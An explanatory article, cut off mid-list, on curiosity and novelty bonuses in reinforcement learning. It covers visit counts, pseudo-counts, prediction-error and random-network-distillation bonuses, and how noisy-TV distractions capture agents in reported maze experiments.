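# Curiosity and novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning: how they capture agents, and whether the drive lasts

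## What is a curiosity or novelty bonus, and how is it calculated?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. A curiosity bonus, or novelty bonus, is an extra amount that the designer adds to the score whenever the agent encounters something new or something its own model failed to predict. Designers add it because many tasks give a nonzero score so rarely that the agent has too little feedback to learn from.

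Papers call the task reward "extrinsic reward" and the bonus added to it "intrinsic reward" or "exploration bonus". *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" to psychology, where people act from extrinsic motivation when they want a prize or a salary, and from intrinsic motivation when they do something for its own sake. Barto acknowledges that the two are hard to distinguish formally.

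The bonus can also distract an agent from its task. In a well-known thought experiment, the noisy TV, an agent with a bonus for surprise finds a television showing static and stays there, because the static never becomes predictable. Behaviour like this, which collects the bonus but sacrifices task reward, is called capture. How easily an agent is captured depends a good deal on what the bonus measures and how fast it shrinks.

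### A maze with one reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in room 1, and the goal is in room 9, the farthest away. At each step the agent can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of +1, and every other step gives 0.

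The state is the situation at a given moment. This agent sees only the last four frames of its view, not its position on a map, so the algorithm treats those frames as the state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the frames and outputs a probability for each of the four actions.

The algorithm tries to make the discounted return as large as possible. This is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

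G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a +1 reward on the hundredth step from now adds about 0.37 to the return, and a +1 on the three-hundredth adds about 0.05. The value function V(s) is the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. In a maze the agent has mastered, V is close to 1 beside the goal and decreases with each room back towards the start.

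Learning spreads backwards from rewards. The value of a state should equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so once the agent has reached the goal a few times, the spot just before the goal gains value, then the spot before that, and eventually the doorway out of room 1. The agent becomes more likely to take an action when it leads somewhere better than the value function estimated. Before the agent first reaches the goal, every reward and return is 0, so no action looks better than any other and this learning cannot begin.

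Burda and colleagues report that an agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With a bonus added, the same algorithm typically ended up reaching the goal every time. Most of their curves are averages of three runs, so "typically" is based on few cases, but the difference is large.

### The bonus and its weight

In its simplest form the arrangement is a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

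The agent learns from the total, and the weight β (beta) sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. At β = 0, the maze agent again has no signal. As β grows, the +1 in room 9 becomes small compared with the bonuses the agent can collect by wandering.

Even a small weight β can give a lasting bonus a large total value. A source that paid a bonus of size b at every step forever would have a discounted value of β·b/(1 − γ), or 100·β·b at γ = 0.99. With β = 0.01 and b = 1, that value is 1, which equals the goal's value from one step away and exceeds its value from room 1. Designers rely on the bonus shrinking as the agent gains experience. In each of the four calculations that follow, it shrinks wherever more experience improves the count or the prediction, with unpredictable noise as the main exception.

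There is no agreed way to choose β. In a side experiment on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues weighted the task reward 1.0 and the bonus 0.01, without tuning. Average scores rose in four games, but in the fifth, Private Eye, the average fell from about 5,020 to about 3,040. Neither result is firm, because there were only three runs per game and the error bars were wide. Burda and colleagues left the best way to combine the two rewards to later work.

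### Visit counts

The oldest of the four calculations needs only a table with one row per state. When the agent enters a state, the program adds one to that state's count n and pays a count-based bonus of

bonus = 1/√n

The first visit to a state gives a bonus of 1, the fourth gives 0.5, and the hundredth gives 0.1. If each room of the maze is one state, then after a hundred visits to room 1 the agent gets ten times as large a bonus for entering a room it has never visited. As the value function is updated with these bonuses, the doorway towards the new room gains value, and the agent heads there until repeated visits have shrunk that room's bonus too. The agent explores further rooms in the same way and eventually reaches room 9.

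The bonus uses a square root because the statistical uncertainty about what an action in a given state leads to shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). A bonus of that size is therefore a proxy for how wrong the agent's estimates might still be. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration* traces the formula to a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman, which adds β/√n to the estimated reward of each action, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. This algorithm has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy.

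Some work uses a bonus of 1/n, which drops much faster, from 1 at the first visit to 0.25 at the fourth and 0.01 at the hundredth. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no algorithm whose bonus stays below a fixed multiple of 1/n can have that kind of guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too early.

Counting visits to each state fails when the state is an image. Two frames of a video game almost never match pixel for pixel, so nearly every count is zero. A familiar corridor with a slightly different shadow then has the same count as a room the agent has never entered.

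### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues got around this by deriving counts from probabilities. They train a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images it has already processed. For a frame x, the calculation is as follows.

1. Read off the probability ρ that the model gives to x.
2. Train the model once on x.
3. Read off the new probability ρ′.
4. Ask which count would explain the change.

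If the agent had really seen x N times among n frames, the probability would have gone from N/n to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Setting ρ and ρ′ equal to those two fractions gives two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ = 0.010 and ρ′ = 0.012, then N = 0.010 × 0.988/0.002, or about 4.9. The agent is treated as if it had seen the frame about five times, though it may never have seen that exact frame before. If ρ is only 0.0001 and one look raises it to 0.0021, N is about 0.05 and the frame counts as almost new, because such a large relative increase implies that the model had little experience of anything like it.

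They added a bonus of 0.05 × (N + 0.01)^(−1/2) to the game score, choosing the coefficient β = 0.05 after a rough search. The 0.01 prevents division by zero and caps the bonus at 0.5. For the two frames above, the bonuses are about 0.022 and 0.20.

They tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. A scripted player stood still for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time it happened, then grew in step with the real count. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which was correct because by the end the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the fraction differed between the two places, so they rank states by familiarity fairly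 well but are poor estimates of the number of visits.

The method also requires that the density model not lower a frame's probability when it trains on that frame, or the formula returns a negative count. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) replaced the original simple model with a neural network called PixelCNN, and they point out that the theory also needs the model's rate of learning to decay over time. If the model kept learning quickly, each viewing of a frame would keep changing its probability, and the method would continue to treat old frames as new.

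### Prediction error in learned features

A count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has met a state, while a prediction-error bonus depends on how badly the agent's model predicted what came next. The simplest prediction-error bonus would forecast the next image pixel by pixel and use the error as the reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rejected this version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, using the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so the error and the bonus stay high, even though the leaves make no difference to anything the agent does.

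Their answer was to predict a summary of the image that leaves out what the agent can neither affect nor be affected by. They call the device the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. It works like this:

1. An encoder network φ turns each frame into a list of 288 numbers, the features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive frames, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and guesses which action the agent took in between. Its mistakes train the encoder. Features that help identify the action survive, and there is no pressure to encode drifting leaves.
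3. A forward model receives φ(sₜ) and the action, and predicts φ(sₜ₊₁).
4. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, times a scaling factor: (η/2)·‖predicted φ(sₜ₊₁) − actual φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

With only two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) against an actual (0.4, 0.1) gives a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and with η = 1 the bonus is 0.10. The forward model then trains on that transition, so the error and the bonus are smaller the next time the agent takes the same action in the same state.

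Here η is the weight. The paper also has a β, set at 0.2, which balances the training of the two models against each other and does not affect how much the bonus counts relative to the task.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze much like the one above, with nine rooms joined by corridors in the game Doom and a reward of +1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the agent without a bonus never reached it, and the agent with the bonus reached it in every run. From 350 steps away, the agent without a bonus again never reached the vest, and the agent with the bonus reached it in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three runs per method. An agent with a pixel-by-pixel bonus reached the vest from the shorter distance but not from the longer one.

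### Random network distillation

The fourth calculation also pays for an error, but the thing to be predicted has nothing to do with the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network with random weights and freeze it. This target network turns any observation into a list of numbers, which are meaningless but always the same for the same observation. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations that the agent collects. The bonus for arriving at sₜ₊₁ is the predictor's squared error:

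bonus = ‖predictor(sₜ₊₁) − target(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Networks tend to be accurate on inputs that resemble their training data and inaccurate elsewhere, so the error is large in places the agent has rarely visited. This makes the error more like a visit count than a forecast. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, and the error on new images of that digit fell steadily as the number of examples rose. Ordinary training methods did not teach the predictor to copy the target network on every possible input. A perfect learner could do so, and then nothing would count as new.

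Before training starts, an agent acts at random to gather observations. The program uses their average and spread to normalize inputs, because a frozen network cannot adapt to an unfamiliar scale. In each round of training, 128 copies of the game run in parallel for 128 steps each. The program computes the bonus for each new observation and divides it by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary. It then updates the policy using the task reward and the bonus together. Finally, it trains the predictor on part of the same batch, which lowers the bonus for what the agent has just seen.

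The division matters for β because raw prediction errors differ enormously between games and between early and late training. Without it, the same β would give the bonus too much influence in some cases and too little in others. With it, Burda and colleagues could use one pair of weights in their Atari experiments, 2 for the task reward and 1 for the bonus. The balance also depends on how the two rewards are discounted. Burda and colleagues keep a separate value function for each, with a discount factor of 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1,000 under the first factor and 100 under the second, so the agent in effect looks ten times further ahead for points than for novelty.

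Designers can also control how fast the bonus fades. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 128 but trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience. Otherwise, the predictor would have learned faster, and the bonus would have faded before the policy could make use of it.

### Bonuses that last and bonuses that reset

Most tasks are divided into episodes. Each episode is a single attempt that ends with success, failure or a time limit, after which the agent returns to the start. All four bonuses, as described so far, are lifetime bonuses, which means that their counts or trained predictors carry over from one episode to the next throughout training. By the thousandth attempt at the maze, the bonus in rooms 1 to 4 is close to zero, whatever the agent does there.

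Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treats this fading as a defect, because the agent has no further incentive to explore once the bonus has decayed to zero. He describes one remedy, a method called Never Give Up, which adds an episodic bonus. The program stores the features of every state the agent visits and wipes the store at the beginning of each episode. The bonus is again one over the square root of a count, where the count is a sum of similarities between the present state and its nearest neighbours in the store, plus a small constant. The agent gets the full bonus the first time it enters room 2 in each attempt, even the thousandth, and a smaller one if it returns during the same attempt. A lifetime part, calculated by random network distillation, controls how much the agent explores over the longer run.

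The two kinds of memory lead to different behaviour. With a lifetime bonus, the maze agent earns most by going where it has never been, and fewer such places remain as it explores. With an episodic bonus, it earns most by visiting as many different rooms as it can on each attempt, and this reward does not run out. An episodic bonus of any size is therefore a permanent part of what the agent learns to maximise, unless the designer reduces β.

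The word "episodic" has a second meaning in this literature. When Burda and colleagues compare episodic and non-episodic bonuses, they mean whether the sum of future bonuses stops at "game over". The agent's memory of what is new does not reset in either case. They prefer to let the sum continue, and give the example of a player called Alice who attempts a risky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her future were worth zero after a game over, she would be too cautious to try, but in fact she would only have to replay the dull beginning. With no task reward, agents trained with non-episodic bonuses found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Burda and colleagues still stop the sum of task rewards at game over, because otherwise an agent could pick up an easy reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat.

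### Curiosity and boredom in 1991

The prediction-error bonus is older than the deep networks that made it popular. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version to 1990, when he used a neural network as a model of the world and rewarded a controller in proportion to that model's errors. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) set out the idea, and *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) restates and revises it.

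The controller receives a reward whenever the world model's prediction is wrong, so it learns to bring about situations the model predicts badly. The model trains on those situations and improves, so its errors and the reward both shrink. The controller then gets "bored" (the quotation marks are Schmidhuber's) and moves on to parts of the world that are still unpredictable. This boredom needs no separate mechanism, because it results from the falling reward.

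He immediately saw that where the world is random, the model never learns to predict it, so the controller keeps collecting reward. Some things are also merely hard to learn, and he wanted a system that would start with the easy ones. The second paper therefore bases the reward on the change in the model's reliability instead of the size of its error, an early form of learning progress. In the test, an agent moved around a world of 100 states whose responses were partly random and partly regular. The model's error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random.

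### An aid to a task, or the whole objective?

Schmidhuber's second paper defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". In the introduction, he says a good predictor is worth having because world models are useful for many control tasks. But his algorithm doesn't need a task and can run with curiosity as its only aim. The reward at each step is the curiosity reward plus the external reward, "if there is any", and the system "might have additional 'pre-wired' goals". In the experiment, he judged the agent only by the quality of its world model.

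Count-based bonuses began as a way to help agents earn the task's reward. Strehl and Littman use a bonus to correct for uncertainty, and their proof concerns how close the agent gets to the best achievable reward. Bellemare and colleagues likewise present their bonus as a way to help agents in games where short-sighted exploration fails.

Pathak and colleagues name three uses for curiosity: reaching rare rewards, exploring in search of new knowledge, and learning skills that might be useful later. For the last two, they trained agents on the bonus alone. One agent crossed more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros and learned to kill and dodge enemies, though it received no specific reward for either. They argue that it learned this because dying confines the agent to a small, familiar part of the game.

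The maze study, by Burda and colleagues, went furthest, making curiosity the entire reward in 54 environments. On 48 Atari games, its agents outscored one that acted at random in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the features, but did worse than random in some games. The stated aim was still to use worlds without rewards as a training ground for "a task of interest". The distillation paper also runs agents on the bonus alone, to isolate its effect before adding the task reward back. The designers generally meant the bonus as an aid, sometimes to a task they had not yet chosen, but repeatedly ran it as the sole objective to find out what it could do.

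The learning algorithm has no access to those intentions, and nothing in its update marks the bonus as a temporary help. Barto starts from the premise that the processes that learn and generate behaviour "don't care" whether a reward is intrinsic or extrinsic. He quotes the first 1991 paper, which also holds that one mechanism serves both ordinary goal-directed learning and curiosity. Yuan adds that a bonus may change which policy is best, unless it is potential-based, a special class of reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent that learns perfectly from the total reward may then end up with a policy that is not the best one for the task.

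## Why does unpredictable noise keep paying a curious agent?

A prediction-error bonus guides exploration well only if it fades once the agent knows a place. Whether it fades depends on why the prediction was wrong.

### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

In the distillation paper, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

1. Too little data. The model has trained on few similar examples, as when the maze agent first enters room 6.
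2. Randomness. The same situation and the same action lead to different outcomes, as with a coin flip or a screen of static.
3. A model too weak for the job. The network lacks some information that it needs, or is too simple to express the rule that governs the outcome.
4. Faulty training. The network could express the rule, but the training procedure fails to find it.

Prediction error can serve as an exploration bonus because a shortage of data is one of its four causes, and the only one that marks something new. In practice the agent receives a single number that mixes all four, so an error of 0.2 in an unexplored room gives the same bonus as an error of 0.2 in front of a screen of static.

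The first two causes match two kinds of uncertainty, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines by whether more data would remove them. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more experience removes it. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty belongs to the environment itself and would remain even with infinite data. Errors from weak models and faulty training fit neither category neatly, because a better network would remove them but more data of the same sort would not. An agent that has to keep its network therefore continues to receive the bonus, much as it does with real randomness.

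### What a perfect model still pays

Suppose the model has learned everything there is to learn. In their maze study, Burda and colleagues define the bonus as the surprisal of what the agent observes, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to it. An outcome the model thought certain pays nothing, and an unlikely one pays a lot. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the average bonus for a transition is

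Σ p(outcome) × (−log p(outcome))

and this sum is the definition of the transition's entropy. With logarithms to base 2, it comes to 0 bits for an outcome that is certain, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for a television that jumps at random among four channels. More training cannot lower these figures, because the model has no mistakes left to correct. An agent that maximises such a bonus will therefore look for the transitions with the highest entropy.

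While the model is wrong, the average bonus is the entropy plus a penalty for the mistake. If the coin is fair but the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the average surprisal is about 1.74 bits. As the model learns, the average falls to 1 bit and stays there. The 0.74 bits that disappear were the useful part of the bonus, since they measured how much the agent had left to learn about the coin.

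### A coin against a goal fifty steps away

Most implementations use squared error instead of surprisal, and the same thing happens. Suppose a fair coin shows +1 or −1 and the model starts by predicting +1. The squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so it averages 2. After enough flips the prediction settles at 0, the mean of the two outcomes, and from then on the squared error is 1 on every flip.

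The agent faces this coin, with a task reward of 1 available 50 steps away. Its discount factor is 0.99, and the bonus has weight β. The calculation ignores any bonuses the agent would earn on the way to the goal.

- Watching the coin forever is worth 100β, like any source that pays β at every step.
- Walking to the goal is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605.

Watching the coin is worth more than collecting the task reward when β exceeds about 0.006. With β = 0.01, watching is worth 1.0, and the policy that maximizes total reward never collects the task reward.

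The agent either leaves at once or stays for good. One more flip earns β but delays the goal by a step, which reduces the goal's discounted value of 0.605 by 1%, or about 0.00605. If β is larger than that loss now, it will be larger at the next step too, because nothing has changed in between.

Whether the agent prefers the coin depends on the goal's distance and the discount factor. With β = 0.005, which is below the threshold for this goal, the coin is worth 0.5, more than any goal over 68 steps away. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes this agent easier to capture, because the goal's value rises only to about 0.95 while the coin's rises to 1,000β. The threshold therefore drops to just under 0.001.

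### The same television under a count-based bonus

A count-based bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent's observations are predictable. Suppose a television replaces the coin. It has four channels, each a fixed image that comes up equally often, and the agent gets a bonus of β/√n for its nth look at a channel. Delaying the goal by a step still loses the agent 0.00605 in reward. With β = 0.01, the third look at a channel gives a bonus of 0.0058, so an agent that plans perfectly watches each channel twice and leaves after eight steps. With β = 0.1, it leaves after 273 looks at each channel, or about 1,100 steps. The coin would have kept the agent watching forever at either value of β.

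Those figures are for counts kept over the agent's lifetime. If the program resets the counts at the start of each episode, the television's bonus returns to its full value and the eight-step delay recurs in every episode.

If the images never repeat, each one is new and earns the bonus β. Watching is then worth 100β, as with the coin, and the threshold is again about 0.006. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a theoretical treatment of added rewards, makes the same distinction for random network distillation, which also scores the image on the screen rather than the transition to it. A television that switches among a few preset images would not distract such an agent, but one that showed an endless series of new images could trap it forever.

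This second television complicates the list of four causes of prediction error. Burda and colleagues choose the fixed target in random network distillation so that the predictor could in principle match it, which removes randomness and weak models as sources of error. When the images never repeat, the remaining error comes from a real shortage of data, the one cause that indicates novelty. Each image is new, but seeing it teaches the agent nothing useful for its task.

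A pseudo-count might do better, depending on the density model. The pseudo-count is large when training on an image raises that image's probability by only a small fraction of its previous value. A model that has learned that the screen shows uniform static gives every new pattern a tiny probability, which hardly changes after training on that pattern. If it rises by a thousandth of itself, the pseudo-count is about 1,000 and the bonus is small, although the agent has never seen the pattern before. A model that memorises individual images would treat each pattern as new.

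### When the agent holds the remote control

Pathak and colleagues use an inverse model to train inverse-dynamics features. These features omit drifting leaves because the leaves carry no information about the agent's action.

That protection fails if the agent's own action triggers the noise. If the television switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button, a change of picture is strong evidence that the agent pressed it. To detect the change, the inverse model needs to know the channel before and after, so training pushes the encoder to represent the channel. The forward model then has to predict the next channel from the current channel and the action, which is impossible because the next channel is random.

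If the television has four equally likely channels, the features can be four numbers, with a 1 for the channel that is showing and 0 for the others. The best forecast is then 0.25 for each channel, so the loss, which is the squared distance to the true answer, is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 at every press. The television that held the count-based agent's attention for eight steps therefore rewards this agent forever, because the next channel stays unpredictable even after all four are familiar.

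Inverse-dynamics features were meant to isolate what the agent controls. With a television remote, the agent controls whether the picture changes but not what it changes to, and the method can't separate the two. Burda and colleagues make the general point that when an agent is itself a source of randomness, it can reward itself without making any progress. They built such a television into their maze. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites their work as showing that inverse-dynamics features are vulnerable to this problem.

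*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) sorts noise into three types. Some noise is independent of everything the agent does or sees, such as static laid over the whole view. Some depends on the state, such as a visible object that wanders at random, and some depends on the action, as with the remote control. Inverse-dynamics features can learn to filter out the independent noise but may fail when the noise depends on the action.

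### Worlds that only look random

This can happen even in an environment with no randomness. Burda and colleagues say that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a class of models or a partial view of the world can lead to the same problem, and small examples support this.

A predictable signal can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. For example, a lamp might repeat the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. An agent that sees only the present value cannot predict the next one, because either value is followed equally often by +1 and −1. Its best forecast is 0 and its squared error is 1 at every step, so it earns the same bonus from the lamp as from the coin. If the agent sees the last two values, it can predict the next one exactly, because the next value is always the opposite of the earlier one, and the bonus falls to zero. The maze agent sees its last four frames, which would be enough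 for this lamp but not for a pattern that depended on something it passed a hundred steps ago.

As an example of a weak model, suppose a lamp shows +1 when two switches are in the same position and −1 when they differ. The agent sees both switches, and all four settings come up equally often. A model that can only add up a separate contribution from each switch can do no better than predict 0, because neither switch alone carries any information about the lamp. Its squared error is again 1, and more data will not reduce it. A network with one more layer could learn the rule if training found it.

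So which things can capture an agent depends on the agent as well as the environment. A larger network or a longer memory removes some of them, at least those that follow a rule, but not random ones such as coin flips.

### Ideal learners and noise

Weak models are only part of the trouble, because noise can also capture an agent with ideal powers of inference. Theorists studied such agents before the noisy TV became a standard test for deep networks. One kind, the knowledge-seeking agent, has no task reward. It assigns a probability to each of a set of possible worlds and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. In one version, the Shannon agent receives −log of the probability it had given to what it observes. In another, the Square agent receives minus that probability. Both therefore receive more reward for less likely observations.

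Rewarding surprise makes sense in a deterministic world. If each action has a definite result in every possible world, the agent can only be unsure what it will observe because it is unsure which world it is in, and each surprise rules some worlds out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are equivalent for sets of deterministic worlds. They differ when worlds may be random, because an unlikely observation may then give the agent no information.

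Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) made this observation in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* and defined a different agent that does not treat noise as information. John Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), shows the failure in a small grid. One square, next to the agent's starting position, emits a random observation at every step. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched it constantly. Aslanides built the grid to trap them, so the experiment shows that the trap exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

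*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains why the agent prefers the noisy square to exploring. The square draws from so many possible observations that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring, and so earns a larger bonus. The same survey describes a milder case with no planted noise, in which the grid contains a dispenser that gives rewards at random. Once an agent has found it, nothing about the layout remains uncertain and the dispenser is the only unpredictable thing left. Both agents stay there, which would look to an onlooker as if they had solved the task.

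### An alarm and a display with nothing to teach

Watching noise costs more when it means giving up something worth knowing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, constructed a world with that choice in it. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses one of two permanent modes:

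- In inspection mode, the machine reports at once whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display then stays off.
- In play mode, there is no report, but the display goes on responding to button presses. The button determines the digit on the display, and a fair coin determines its colour.

The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display. The agent can observe the alarm in either mode.

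Inspecting gives the agent strictly more knowledge than playing. An agent that inspects can reproduce the display's output by tossing a coin, but an agent that plays can never recover the report it missed, because any finite period of silence fits both a late alarm and no alarm. In the worst case, it can do no better than guess whether the alarm will ever ring.

The count-based bonus in this test is one over the square root of a pseudo-count, which here is one more than the number of times the agent has already seen the observation. There are four possible observations. After inspection, the agent gets the same blank reading almost every time, with at most two exceptions in the whole history. In play mode, several different observations keep turning up, so each one's count grows more slowly and the bonus shrinks more slowly. By the bounds in the proof, over 10,000 steps inspection earns a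 total bonus of at most 202 and steady play at least 278. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every horizon of 64 steps or more, every best policy skips inspection. They chose 64 for convenience, and the true threshold may be lower. If the horizon is infinite, all policies tie, because each has an infinite total bonus and a long-run average of zero.

The two prediction rewards, Shannon and Square, give a starker result. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the best policies are exactly those that skip inspection. A comparison of the Shannon reward at each step shows why no discount can help:

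| Moment | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each display reading | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| First alarm reading | 0.5 bits | 0.81 bits |

At startup, the report about the alarm and a meaningless random label are equally surprising. After that, play earns one bit from the coloured coin at every display reading. It also earns more when the agent checks the alarm, because an agent that skipped the report is less sure what will happen. Play therefore earns at least as much as inspection at every step and more at some, so changing the weights on the steps cannot make inspection better. An agent rewarded for information gain, by contrast, chooses inspection at all of these discounts.

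Viteri and colleagues credit Orseau and colleagues with first observing that curious agents are attracted to noise. Viteri's group adds an exact description of every optimal policy in one fixed world. They also show that a count-based bonus can favour noise even as the bonus fades, although the four-channel television example might suggest otherwise. Whether it does depends on how fast the bonus fades compared with the alternative.

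The result concerns policies that maximise the bonus perfectly, in a world designed for the proof, with no task reward and no second chance to inspect. Viteri and colleagues say it is not a claim about training. A learning algorithm may never find the best policy. It may also try inspection during training, which could give it evidence that the final policy would never collect.

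## What happened when a noisy distraction was placed beside a goal?

An agent that perfectly maximised its total reward would either leave a source of noise at once or stay for good. Trained agents don't always do either, because they approach the best policy slowly and sometimes never reach it. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem in their game experiments, so they added a television to their maze to test for it.

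### A television in the nine-room maze

Burda and colleagues used the maze described earlier, with a task reward of +1 in room 9 and none elsewhere. They added a television and an action that let the agent switch it to a random channel.

The experiment compared two prediction-error bonuses that differed in the features the forward model had to predict. One used inverse-dynamics features, which fail to filter out noise that the agent's own actions trigger. The other used random features, which come from an encoder whose random weights never change. Random network distillation also uses a frozen network, but its predictor receives the frame whose features it must match. With random features, the forward model must predict the features of a frame it hasn't yet received, and the frozen encoder has no mechanism for excluding the picture on the screen.

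Burda and colleagues ran 32 copies of the maze in parallel and collected 512 steps from each between updates, compared with 128 in their other experiments. The longer stretches helped the network learn quickly from the rare times the agent found the goal.

The television "drastically slows down learning", according to the paper, but agents trained for long enough sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The paper shows the effect only as curves, so it gives no figure for the delay. It also doesn't report how many runs succeeded, and since most of its curves come from only three runs, "sometimes" could mean a single run.

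Other accounts differ on whether the agent ever leaves the television. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a post about the company's later work, says the agent "sometimes gets trapped". Harri Edwards, one of the experimenters, told the news site Quartz that the agent sometimes left the television, but only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than the next channel. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) retells the thought experiment and concludes that the agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. That is a fair prediction for a perfect maximiser with a large enough bonus weight, but not all the trained agents behaved this way.

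Edwards's remark can't fully explain the agents that recovered. As training goes on, the rooms become predictable and their bonus shrinks, while the random channels keep producing one. If only the bonus mattered, the television should become increasingly attractive relative to the rooms. An agent that reliably walks to room 9 late in training is more likely doing so for the +1. On this reading, the television delayed the discovery of the goal, but the goal was worth more than the channels once the value function reflected the reward. Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

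In those runs, the capture was temporary, at least as measured by task reward. Task reward can't show whether the agents also lost interest in the television, because an agent that flips through a dozen channels and then walks to the goal collects the same +1 as one that goes straight there. In the runs that had not recovered when training stopped, slow learning and permanent capture would look the same.

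The distracted agents still did better than agents with no bonus, which never found the goal in the maze without a television. The noise removed much of the bonus's benefit, but some of that benefit remained in the runs that recovered.

### A television the agent carries

In the maze just described, the agent could walk away from the television. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) gave their agent a television it could watch from anywhere. The agent searches a three-dimensional maze with a random layout for a red box, which gives a reward of +1. It can turn left, turn right, move forward or watch television. Each time it watches, it sees a newly generated image of white noise.

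Because its images never repeat, this television could in theory trap an agent that uses random network distillation. Le and colleagues tested that method with and without their own addition, called a surprise memory, and also tested a bonus based on disagreement among several prediction models. For comparison, they trained an agent without a bonus, which received no reward for watching. Each agent had five runs of 4 million steps.

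The agent without a bonus scored 0.85, the agent with the surprise memory scored 0.9, and every other agent with a bonus scored below 0.85. Le and colleagues plot the score of plain random network distillation but don't give the number. They say the memory improved it by around 25%, which would put the plain version at about 0.72 if that is a ratio, or about 0.65 if it means percentage points. The box gives a reward of +1, so the score is roughly the share of attempts in which the agent found it. Plain random network distillation would then have failed in about three attempts out of ten, compared with one or two for the agent without a bonus.

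The distraction only partly captured the agent, which still found the box most of the time, but less often than it would have without a curiosity bonus. In the nine-room maze, by contrast, even a distracted agent could beat one without a bonus. The likely reason is that the red-box maze was easier. An agent with no bonus solved it 85% of the time, so the bonus could do little to offset the harm from the distraction.

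The experiment doesn't show whether the capture would have lasted, because training ended at 4 million steps. Throughout training, the agent using plain random network distillation collected more bonus and watched more television than the agent using the version with the memory. Le and colleagues tuned several settings for random network distillation and reused them for their own method, which is fair to the baseline, but they left the bonus weight β at 1. A smaller weight might have made the television less attractive, but it would also have weakened whatever help the bonus gave.

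### What the surprise memory adds

Random network distillation bases its bonus on the size of the prediction error, while the surprise memory bases its bonus on how unfamiliar the error is. Suppose one prediction misses by 3 on one feature and 4 on another, and a second prediction misses by 5 on the first feature and 0 on the other. The squared error is 25 in both cases, so random network distillation gives both the same bonus. If the agent has seen the first pattern of error hundreds of times and the second never, the surprise memory gives a much larger bonus for the second.

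The calculation has four steps:

1. The predictor's output minus the correct output gives a list of numbers, 512 of them in the typical setting. Le and colleagues call this list the surprise.
2. A short-term memory holds compressed versions of the last 128 surprises. The program mixes them, with learned weights, into the closest match it can make to the present surprise. It empties this memory at the end of each episode.
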